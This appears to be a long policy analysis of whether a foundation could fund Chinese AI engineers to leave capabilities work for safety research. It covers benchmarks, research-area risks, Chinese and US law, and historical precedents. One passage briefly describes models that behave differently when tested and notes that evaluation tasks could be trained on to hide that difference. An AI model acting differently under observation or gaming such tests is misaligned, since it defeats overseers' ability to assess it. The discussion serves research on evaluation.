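Ren and colleagues list the relabelling of work in grant applications as one of three sources of safetywashing. They recommend that researchers report how closely new safety benchmarks correlate with capability. A foundation could require this, and could also ask grantees to test a method without changing the underlying model. Suppose a university's safety score rises from 60 to 75 after it adds a new method and switches to a stronger model. If the stronger model scores 72 without the method, the method accounts for only three of the 15 points.

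However, a high correlation means only that more capable models do better on a safety test, not that research on the test's subject makes models more capable. A low correlation does not rule out capability externalities either. The biological weapons benchmark has the most negative correlation in the table, yet a developer who wanted a model with that knowledge could use the questions to track progress. The study also left out interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks, so the method would not have flagged the work on induction heads.

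Later research supports the view that some safety properties are separate from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured whether models knowingly say false things under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty, so a developer could not have faked progress on honesty by building a bigger model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than would be expected from general progress.

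The exact correlations are less dependable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether they are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20 models. On the same 20 models, a measure that also counted the unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71. Ren and colleagues tested only 26 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, so a foundation should recalculate their figures before using any of them in a contract.

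A grantee could also raise a safety score without improving safety or capability. Wang and colleagues found that a program calling every record unsafe would get 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks that the designers chose in advance. A university that knew which risks a benchmark covered could prepare for them. The foundation therefore could not simply pay by the score and would need people who could read and judge the research.

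### Grading four kinds of grant

Bucknall and colleagues take a different approach and grade areas of research by what could go wrong if rivals worked on them together. They consider four risks. The work could advance AI capabilities worldwide, or help a rival in particular. It could reveal other secrets, for example about a country's computer networks. Or it could give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm, such as hiding a weakness in shared software. They grade four areas:

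| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival in particular | Reveals other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

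They favour verification because it mostly checks claims about a system without improving it, and the parties can agree in advance what to check. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Suppose the foundation pays the engineer to work out how an inspector could confirm that a training run used 10,000 chips for 30 days. She would be very good at this because she has spent years learning how much computing a given model needs and would notice if a declaration was implausible.

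She might have to learn details of chips or data centres that their owners want to keep secret, and a dishonest partner could build a way to fake compliance into the tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also warn that some methods for proving how a model behaves could reveal properties its developers did not know about, so the grant should fund only tools for counting computing power. With that limit, this is probably the best of the four grants for her.

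Protocols get the lowest grades because they record what both sides already know. A grant might pay for a common definition of an AI incident and a form for reporting one. The United States could learn from this, since RAND notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the start of 2025 required some form of incident reporting. The main danger is that a government or company uses the standard to favour its own interests. The project would leak almost nothing, but it would also divert almost no effort from capabilities work, because it needs people who know about regulation and might need the engineer for only a few weeks.

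A grant for infrastructure might buy Chinese universities a shared cluster of 1,000 chips for safety experiments. If they used a quarter of its time to study how to train models faster, the foundation would in effect give capabilities research 250 chips. Bucknall and colleagues think the effect on capabilities would be limited, since plenty of infrastructure already exists, and that sharing a system makes misuse easier to detect. But the foundation would have to inspect what people ran on it. Paying for testing software like Inspect, which the British government's AI safety institute has already made public, would be safer.

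Evaluations vary the most in how easily they can be kept apart from capabilities work. Testing whether models can attack computer networks requires expert knowledge of such attacks, and the test tasks could be used as training material. The engineer's project, which tests whether models can tell that they are being tested, doesn't require that knowledge. But a company could train a model on her tasks until they no longer showed a difference in its behaviour, even if it still behaved worse in ordinary use than in tests. She could reduce this risk by publishing her method and keeping most of the tasks private.

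*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the edition before the one described earlier, is more favourable to this area, describing some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest. This is compatible with the grades in the table, because Bucknall and colleagues do not say that rivals should avoid all evaluations, and they see little danger in testing for things like bias or false statements.

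The grades are the researchers' judgements about cooperation between rivals rather than hiring, so they don't reflect what a researcher does after the grant ends. They also don't cover RLHF or interpretability as separate areas, although these are two of the clearest cases of safety research that raised capabilities. A funder would have to grade those areas itself. RLHF would presumably do badly on the first two risks. Interpretability is harder to grade because most of its findings have no obvious use in building models, though a few do.

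### What a contract can limit

The simplest grant condition is a list of topics. The foundation could allow research on verification, incident reporting and honesty, and exclude cyberattack tasks, new model designs and general training on human ratings. This would stop a grantee from openly spending the money on faster training. It would not have stopped the findings on induction heads from leaking into capabilities work, because Olsson's team was studying how existing models work, and any list that included interpretability would have allowed that research. Excluding interpretability altogether would also exclude research that might show whether a model is safe.

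Publication is harder to set rules for, because a rule that reduces one risk can increase another. Requiring the university to publish everything stops a nearby company from keeping a useful result to itself, but it also gives the result to every other developer. Fewer developers learn of results that the university keeps private, but those that do are likely to be Chinese companies with contacts in the department. A funding government that wants to stay ahead of China would therefore probably prefer publication. A foundation that fears powerful AI anywhere might want some results kept secret, but it would then be paying for secret AI research in a rival state, which neither government is likely to welcome.

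A compromise would be to publish by default after a review panel has had 60 days to look for sensitive material. The panel could remove attack tasks or prompts that bring out dangerous abilities, but would be worse at spotting a harmless-looking finding that someone will use in a new design a year later. A more cautious panel would also hold back more useful safety research.

A contract also binds only the people who sign it. One test of social bias included easier questions purely for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on those questions as a measure of safety. They add that early measures of how well models cope with distorted images controlled for general capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. A Chinese company that downloads a university's published test has no obligation to use it as the foundation intended, and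 the foundation can do little if the company uses safety research to make its products reliable enough to sell more widely.

The foundation has the most control over money and equipment. It could pay in instalments, check the records of what ran on the chips it bought, and stop paying if a project moved into capabilities work. This would let it catch a university using those chips to train a commercial model, but it would not prevent an engineer from describing a promising idea to a former colleague or returning to her old job after the grant ended.

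## Whether the host government would permit it

The engineer in Beijing cannot safely sign the foundation's contract, whatever its terms, unless her government allows the arrangement. Chinese officials would have to accept a foreign organisation paying her to give up capabilities work, and keep accepting it for three years.

A host government can gain money, knowledge and international standing from foreign research funding. The money would matter little to China, whose ministries could easily cover the $3 million a year that the student scheme described earlier would cost. The knowledge would be more useful, since a way to tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested would help Chinese regulators as much as American ones. Standing may matter most. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concludes that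 Beijing probably backed a national AI safety body mainly to gain a place in global discussions.

The Chinese government fears losing people and secrets. In March 2025, officials reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States over concerns about data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. A foreign funder would also gain some say over what Chinese universities study. The list of topics in the foundation's contract would exclude new model designs, and a government trying to catch up with the United States would want its best people working on those.

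Joint safety work mostly avoids these problems. If the engineer spends three days in Singapore comparing tests with American researchers, China keeps her and learns something. Redirection succeeds only if the host country loses capabilities research, so a Chinese official would read the foundation's estimate of net diversion as a measure of the damage to China.

A government might accept losing capabilities researchers to a foreign foundation if its rival accepted an equal loss, for instance if Washington let a Chinese foundation hire as many people away from OpenAI. But two governments that had agreed to slow down together could order their own companies to do so, and would have little need for foreign foundations to hire engineers away.

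The foundation would struggle to present the programme as ordinary support for safety research, because its contract would require applicants to have worked on capabilities recently and to resign. If officials worked out the purpose a year later, they could severely punish the engineer and the professor who had hired her, but could do little to the foundation's staff in California.

### How a foreign grant reaches a Chinese university

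China's law on the activities of overseas NGOs took effect on 1 January 2017. It placed foreign charities under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, while Chinese charities stayed under the Ministry of Civil Affairs. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains how the system works in its guide *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026).

The foundation's lawyers would begin by asking whether the law covers the grant at all. This is surprisingly hard to answer. Terms such as "natural sciences" and "engineering technology" are so open to interpretation that foreign groups often cannot tell, according to China Briefing's *NGO Accounting and Compliance in China*. A wrong guess could be costly for the engineer, because Chinese organisations and individuals may not accept money from a foreign NGO that has neither registered nor filed its activity with the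 authorities. The foundation therefore could not simply pay her bank account directly, as the ISTC did with its scientists. It would first have to follow one of two routes:

| | Temporary activity | Representative office |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to one year | Long-term |
| Who does the paperwork | The Chinese partner | The foundation |
| Who else must take part | A qualified Chinese partner | A government-approved sponsor |
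| Where it goes | The local registration authority, at least 15 days before the start | The provincial police |
| Main condition | The partner must be of a permitted type | The foundation must have been active outside mainland China for at least two years |

The temporary route is simpler. The partner must be a state body, an official "mass organisation", a public institution or a registered social organisation. Peking University should qualify as a public institution, but a private company such as DeepSeek would not.

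Some of the independent safety groups that seemed the safest recipients, and that most need foreign money, would probably not be permitted to take it either. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) notes that many informal Chinese groups register as businesses or attach themselves to another organisation. Those that register as social organisations must report their international contacts and seek approval for foreign donations. A draft regulation from 2018 would have let four categories of group register without a supervising agency, but the Ministry of Civil Affairs left it out of its legislative agenda in June 2026.

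The one-year limit is also awkward for a three-year grant. If officials let the university file again each year, the engineer's pay would depend on three separate decisions. If each filing has an 80% chance of approval, the chance that she is paid for all three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 90% a year it is still only 73%, which is not much security for someone resigning from a permanent job.

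A representative office would suit a longer programme, but the foundation would need a sponsor before it could register. The official sponsor directory includes ministries and bodies such as the China Association for Science and Technology. Morgan Lewis reports that many hesitate to act as sponsors because the law is vague about their duties and they worry about being held liable for what the foreign group does. An official who agreed to sponsor a foundation that wanted to hire engineers away from DeepSeek would take a large risk for almost no reward. Once registered, the foundation would have to file a plan of its activities and undergo an inspection every year, so the police would learn how many engineers it hoped to recruit.

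The law also forbids foreign NGOs from funding political activities. Research into how models behave when tested is not obviously political, but an official who disliked the programme could argue that paying people to stop advancing Chinese AI is a political activity.

### Data and know-how

Once the grant started, the university and the foundation would have to be careful about what they sent abroad. Morgan Lewis says the authorities look especially closely at foreign NGOs' transfers of sensitive personal information and "important data", under laws on personal information and data security. The engineer could avoid most of this scrutiny by testing a published model with her own tasks. If she wanted to study real users' conversations and share them with colleagues in California, the university's lawyers would probably stop her. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) mentions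 a September report that China's internet regulator was checking whether the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' requests to Claude.

Her knowledge of how to train models cheaply could be a bigger problem than her data. A regulation on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, forbids Chinese investors from using foreign investments to transfer technology whose export China bans or restricts. CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* explains that "transfer" now includes sending technical staff abroad, arranging for people to work abroad, and giving guidance or training across borders. Another law firm, Pillsbury, reads the regulation as covering indirect transfers of restricted know-how through such assignments.

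The regulation binds investors, so foreign funding alone would not make it apply to a research grant. But it suggests that Chinese officials now treat an engineer's knowledge as something she can export, even if she carries no files. If the foundation arranged a weekly video call for her to explain to American researchers how her old company kept its training runs stable, the foundation would be requesting roughly what the rule was written to prevent. The verification project discussed earlier would need particular care because it draws on the same expertise.

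### Shanghai's offer to foreign NGOs

Some recent changes in Shanghai have made it easier for foreign organisations to operate there. Since January 2025, the city's Pudong district has had a scheme to help them find a sponsor. In January 2026, authorities in Pudong's Lin-gang area became able to sponsor technology organisations themselves. They will also refund half of some costs, up to 2 million yuan for a global event, and help with access to the international internet, which a safety researcher would need every day. In 2025, 62 foreign NGOs opened new offices in China, the most in five years, and 15 of those were in Shanghai.

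A foundation that wanted to fund a conference on testing AI models could benefit from these incentives and might recover some of its spending. The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a natural local partner. But Morgan Lewis stresses that national law still applies in these areas, and the incentives exist to attract organisations that bring expertise into China. A programme designed to take expertise out of Chinese companies would have no particular claim to them.

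### Restrictions on travel

While Shanghai was courting foreign NGOs, other parts of the Chinese government were making it harder for leading AI researchers to go abroad. Most of what is known comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (26 May 2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel overseas. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that the controls had begun at DeepSeek earlier in the year and that companies were asking top engineers to hand over their passports.

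China has long held the passports of some academics and managers of state-owned companies. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) points out that travel restrictions now extend to private companies. The new restrictions cover founders, researchers and executives, but it is unclear whether officials choose people by seniority or by the work they do. In April the government had also told the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, and had stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

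Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) describes the formal rule that followed, a 19-article regulation issued on 31 July and in force since 15 September. One provision allows the authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may threaten industrial or technological security. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) summarises this as barring anyone deemed a potential threat to technology security. That is somewhat broader than the official description, which requires a violation first.

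The same regulation provides for bans of six months to three years for people who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The internet regulator tried to reassure the public that the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now extended to the families of some researchers and executives. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need permission even for a short trip. This is not a complete ban on travel, and it is unclear how many families it affects. InternetUA adds that the government plans to put more people on the list over time.

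These rules would do the most harm to exchanges and joint institutes. The engineer might now have to apply to the authorities and get her passport back before spending three days in Singapore. Whoever invited her would also be responsible for the accuracy of the invitation letter, so a foundation could not safely describe a recruitment event as a workshop. A joint institute outside China could hire from the Chinese universities but would be unlikely to get anyone senior from DeepSeek.

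The reported travel restrictions do not forbid a grant for work inside China, because an engineer who moves from a company to Peking University does not cross a border. But if officials consider her too valuable to travel abroad without permission, they are unlikely to let a foreign foundation pay her to stop doing the work that makes her valuable. They would object less to the loss of a junior engineer, but that loss would also have little effect on the company's work.

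The restrictions could also push some younger people towards safety research. InternetUA's account of the Bloomberg report suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or go abroad. A student who expects to lose her passport if she joins a frontier team might prefer a university post that lets her attend conferences, even at lower pay. Damien Ma of Carnegie China told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. If he is right, the restrictions might give a foreign foundation a small advantage with students, at least until they also cover safety researchers.

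The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues from the travel curbs and the investment rules that Beijing has started to govern scientists as it governs other strategic assets. That seems fair. Governments sometimes sell strategic assets to rivals, but rarely when the rival wants to take them out of use, so Beijing seems unlikely to permit foreign funding meant to draw its researchers away from capabilities work.

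### Chinese support for safety research

The restrictions do not mean that the Chinese government is hostile to AI safety. In February 2025, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of an international AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues describe it as a network of existing institutions rather than a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

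The people behind the association are well connected. Andrew Yao, who took part in the Venice meeting, has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the association and said that it had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish which department gave that support, but thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency.

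CnAISDA would make a good first contact for a foundation but a poor recipient of its funding. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute it compares itself to had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and its website was only in English. It could introduce a foundation to its members, but those members would then have to go through the filing process themselves.

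A document from the launch called on countries to invest more in safety research and to build international research networks. Two new safety posts at Tsinghua would fit that request well. However, the association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese, which suggests this openness may have limits.

The Chinese government has already made AI safety one of its goals. At a meeting in July 2024, the Communist Party called for a system to supervise AI safety, and in April 2025 an official summary of a Politburo study session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed a domestic set of safety commitments. But Singer and colleagues think the leadership's immediate priority is economic growth from AI. They argue that ideas about AI safety can spread between rivals when they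 "complement rather than challenge national interests". By that standard, there is a reasonable chance that the government would permit a foreign grant for more safety researchers, but it would be very unlikely to permit one that drew away a company's whole training team.

Chinese support for talking to the United States about AI is also fairly strong. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing on 15 September 2026 that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because of a growing need for cooperation, ABC News reports. Two Tsinghua researchers made more specific proposals in *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), which the state newspaper China Daily published just as Xi arrived in Washington for that month's summit. Sun Chenghao wanted each government to name the departments responsible, agree which incidents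 it would report, and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. Zhou Bo suggested a channel for AI crises with clear conditions for using it.

None of the three currently holds a government post, but state media would be unlikely to print the two researchers' views during a summit if the leadership objected. They ask for contact between officials and experts. They don't ask for foreign money or suggest that either side should have fewer people working on capabilities.

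### The reaction to Amodei's essay

The official mood was different a few days before the summit, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development on safety grounds. According to ABC News, he wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its limits on sales of the most advanced chips.

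On 14 September China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector, full of provisions for containing China.

This is limited evidence of how Beijing would respond to grants. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and does not let them use its products in China, so Beijing had commercial reasons to dislike his essay. Chip restrictions are also coercive, whereas the engineer could refuse a grant. Cui spoke in favour of dialogue the next day, so the essay had not turned Chinese opinion against cooperation in general.

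Amodei could have called for cooperation on safety without supporting chip restrictions, and Beijing would presumably have minded less. A redirection programme doesn't have that option, because it pays engineers to leave capabilities work in order to slow China down. If Global Times found the foundation's estimate of net diversion, it could publish the same article about the programme and name the Chinese researchers the foundation pays.

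### How Russia limited and then ended its consent

Russia invited the ISTC in, which is more than any AI funder can expect from China, but still kept the centre from reaching some of its scientists. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) explains that the agreements creating the ISTC and its sister centre in Ukraine required the host government to approve every project. Scientists sent their proposals through their institutes to their own government, which certified their weapons experience and forwarded the proposals to the funders. Officials told GAO that the governments approved most of them.

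Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's Ministry of Defence never submitted any proposals, so Russia never had to refuse one. The Americans were especially worried about these institutes because Russia's plans for the biological weapons programme it had inherited were unclear. The atomic energy ministry was more direct and kept survey researchers out of its institutes. China could also hold back its most important researchers without a public dispute. Its universities would submit plenty of applications for recent graduates, but none for the people who run DeepSeek's largest training runs.

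The terms of consent also limited what funders could check. Auditors could look at the scientists' work on the funded projects, but the project agreements did not let them ask what the scientists did with the rest of their time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior weapons scientists on American-funded projects spent four and a half months or less on them. In the earlier formula, s would be at most 0.375 for these people. The State Department knew little about what they did for the rest of the year. A Chinese university would probably be at least as reluctant to let a foreign foundation monitor its staff outside the project.

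On 11 August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would withdraw from the ISTC, and in June 2011 the government said it would leave by 2015. According to WMD Junction, Russia made this decision because its officials and security agencies had long complained about the centre's tax-free status and suspected that it exposed the country to military and commercial espionage. They also thought its work in Russia was finished, because most of the Soviet-era scientists had died or retired and the state was spending more on science again.

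The atomic energy ministry had meanwhile become Rosatom, a state corporation that was winning contracts to build nuclear power plants abroad. It was still responsible for coordinating Russia's part in the ISTC, a role that a columnist in the government's newspaper called a burden. Rosatom was competing with companies from the countries that paid for the grants. Chinese AI companies already compete with companies from the countries that would pay for AI safety grants.

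The announcement left the future of about 342 projects uncertain for nine months. Russia then agreed to let all projects already approved for funding finish before it gave its formal six months' notice. A foundation should try to get a similar promise in writing. The engineer would be taking a much smaller risk if her grant could run to the end even after China had closed the programme to new applicants.

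Most of the tens of thousands of Russian scientists who had received ISTC grants supported the center, but they could not save it. China's safety researchers may be better protected, because Yao and Xue have the access to the leadership that Russian physicists had lost by 2010. They could defend a joint testing project if officials began to doubt it, but they seem less likely to use their influence for a foreign scheme to take engineers out of Chinese companies.

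### Foreign funding in Russia and Iran today

Russia has become far more hostile to foreign money since it left the ISTC. A 2012 law required organisations that received foreign funds and engaged in loosely defined political activity to register as "foreign agents". In 2015 the justice ministry applied the label to the Dynasty Foundation, a science charity set up by a Russian businessman, and it closed. A law passed that year lets prosecutors declare a foreign organisation "undesirable", after which Russians who work with it risk prosecution. Within months prosecutors had applied it to the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network. Since 2022 officials have been able to label people foreign agents even if they receive no foreign money, if they decide those people are under foreign influence.

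Iran has been more blunt. In January 2010 its intelligence ministry published a list of 60 foreign organisations and forbade Iranians to cooperate with them or take their money. Soros's network was on that list too.

An American foundation almost certainly could not pay AI researchers openly in either country. China does at least give foreign organisations a legal way to operate, and they had 728 registered offices there in March 2026.

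## Whether the funding government would permit it

Suppose a foundation in California wants to pay a safety team at Peking University (a professor, three students and an engineer) to spend three years studying whether models behave differently when they are being tested. A professor at Berkeley would help with some of the papers. Under the American rules in force in December 2026, the foundation could probably do this legally unless the university were on a government list restricting such dealings, the grant included advanced chips, or the money came from taxpayers.

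### Checking the names

The foundation's lawyers would start with the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals, the people and organisations whom Americans may not pay. The ban also covers anything at least half owned by those on the list. China as a whole is not under this kind of sanction, but Iran and North Korea are, so a similar grant to a university in Tehran would generally need a Treasury licence. The Treasury also lists Chinese military-industrial companies, but this only stops Americans from trading their securities and would not block a grant.

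The Commerce Department's Entity List is more likely to cause trouble. An American needs a licence to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology that fall under the export rules, and officials often refuse. The requirement doesn't cover money, so in principle the foundation could pay salaries at Beihang University in Beijing, which has been on the list for years. It would need a licence to send the same team laptops from California.

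Few foundations would try to fund this work. A bank might refuse the transfer, and the Berkeley professor would need to clear every unpublished file before she sent it. The export rules also forbid Americans to finance a purchase that they know is illegal, so the foundation could not knowingly let the university spend the grant on smuggled chips. Another rule bars Americans from providing services that they know may help Chinese military intelligence, even if they export nothing.

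Some of the listed organisations work on AI safety. In 2025 the Commerce Department added to the list the AI company Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is a member of the Chinese safety association described earlier.

Ownership may soon matter as well. Under the Affiliates Rule, any organisation that is at least 50% owned by listed entities automatically faces the same restrictions as they do (US Commerce Department, Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule is on hold until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). A three-year grant that started in December 2026 would be about a month old by then. If the grant funded a laboratory that a listed company ran with a university, and the company owned 60% of it, the laboratory could then need licences for its American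 software.

### Sharing know-how

Export rules also cover knowledge shared by email or video call. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese visitor in Berkeley counts as an export to China.

The project's main protection is that it will publish its results. Section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations exempts technology and software that arise from fundamental research. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and have not agreed to restrict for commercial or national-security reasons. Section 734.7 exempts material that is already public. The Berkeley professor could therefore send the team any published paper or openly released model, even if the team's university were on the Entity List.

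This exemption fits badly with the panel discussed earlier, which would have 60 days to remove sensitive material before publication. The regulation treats research as intended for publication only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish it. If the panel permanently held back 100 tasks in which a model attacks a computer network, to avoid helping capabilities research, those tasks would probably lose the exemption and become legally harder to share.

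A project that loses the exemption may still not need a licence. Most know-how about training and testing language models is not on the list of controlled technologies, so a university that is not itself on a restricted list could usually receive it. Attack tasks are more likely to need a licence because the Commerce Department controls some tools for breaking into computers.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced a licence requirement for the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The government never enforced it, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule removed the classification for these weights in November 2026. American law therefore strictly controls the chips that train a model but no longer has a special category for the trained model, although a company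 like OpenAI is still unlikely to share its weights with a Chinese university.

### Tax rules for the foundation

American tax law lets a private foundation make grants abroad for charitable purposes, including scientific research in the public interest. But section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code puts a 20% tax on spending that breaks the rules, and a much larger tax if the foundation does not correct the mistake.

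How much paperwork this involves depends on the recipient. The tax regulations treat an agency or instrumentality of a foreign government much like an American public charity if the grant is exclusively for charitable purposes. A Chinese state university may qualify. An independent safety group registered as a business would not, so the foundation would have to exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means investigating the group beforehand, signing an agreement on how it may use the money, collecting regular reports and describing the grant to the tax authorities. The foundation could fund a company's safety research in the same way.

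Paying the engineer directly, as the ISTC paid its scientists, would be subject to other rules. A foundation generally needs the tax authorities to approve how it chooses individuals before it gives them grants for study or research. Its lawyers would also want the research alone to justify the grant, because testing models is easy to defend as charity, while paying someone to stop making a company's product cheaper is a much less familiar charitable purpose.

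### Research-security rules for the American partner

The Berkeley professor has more to lose than the foundation because she probably holds federal grants. The agencies that award them require her to disclose her other research support and her foreign appointments. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also bars federally funded researchers from "malign foreign talent recruitment programs". These are, roughly, schemes in which a country such as China offers a researcher money or a post with improper conditions, such as hiding the relationship. The foundation's plan for Chinese laboratories is something like what Congress wanted to stop Beijing from doing to American ones.

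The act allows joint papers, conferences and other open exchanges of research. The professor could write papers with the team in Beijing, but she might lose her federal grants if she took a paid honorary post at their university. Her university would have to report any gifts or contracts from the Chinese side worth $250,000 or more in a year. This should rarely come up, because the foundation's money goes to the Chinese side.

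### If the money is federal

A government agency would find the same project much harder to fund. The National Science Foundation rarely pays foreign organisations directly. Since 2011 Congress has also used spending laws to bar NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China unless they get specific authorisation or certify that the work poses no security risk. The White House office coordinates federal science policy, so it would normally help design a joint research programme.

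The United States and China renewed their science agreement for five years in December 2024, but it now covers only basic research. The State Department said the agreement would not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. An official could argue that testing models for dishonesty isn't developing AI, but few would want to defend that position before a congressional committee. By contrast, Congress provided much of the money for the Soviet programmes.

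### If the grant includes computing power

A safety team that wants to test large models needs chips, which American rules restrict most strictly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes clear that sending advanced chips to an organisation with its headquarters in China requires a licence wherever the organisation is located, so sending them to a branch of the university in Singapore would still require one.

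A licence is at least possible. In January 2026 the US government stopped presuming that it would deny licences to export certain chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best chip China can buy this way is Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

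The foundation could instead rent the team time on chips in another country, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes this harder. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, which the 1,000-chip cluster imagined earlier would exceed.

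Even a small rental could be a problem, because the threshold appears to apply to all such customers of a data centre combined. If a data centre in Malaysia already provides Chinese companies with the equivalent of 700 H200s, another 100 for the safety team could take it over the limit. The rule refers to "companies", which might not include universities, but a cautious operator would probably turn the team away rather than risk breaking the rule. Operators that were already over the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

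The simplest solution is for the Berkeley professor to run the experiments. The team in Beijing would send her the test tasks, and they would publish the results together. This would also stop the university from using the chips to train its own models, although the team would have to wait for her whenever it wanted to change an experiment.

| Version of the grant | Main obstacle | Likely answer |
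|---|---|---|
| Private money for salaries at an unlisted university, with open results | Name checks and tax paperwork | Yes |
| The same, at a listed university or company | Licences for equipment and unpublished technology | Money alone may be legal, but few would risk it |
| Advanced chips for the university | Export licence | Depends on the case |
| Rented computing abroad | Limit on the data centre's Chinese customers | Small amounts, if an operator agrees |
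| Federal money | Limits set by Congress and the agencies | Very unlikely |

### British and European rules

A British foundation would face similar questions. Britain also controls technology exports, and its government can require a licence even for technology that isn't on a control list if it suspects a military use in China. If the engineer wanted to spend six months in London, she might need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets foreign researchers in sensitive subjects.

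The EU exempts public information and basic scientific research from its controls on dual-use technology, but its definition of basic research excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal. A project to build a better test for AI models might therefore not be exempt until the team published it. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, bars Chinese organisations from its "innovation actions", the projects closest to commercial use. As in the United States, private money for open research faces fewer obstacles than public money.

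### The AI dialogue of 2026

The basic grant is legal mostly because no rule prohibits it. Whether it would stay legal for three years depends on politics, and the new US-China dialogue gives some indication of what the American government currently wants.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026 for a round of trade talks. The talks included the two countries' first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

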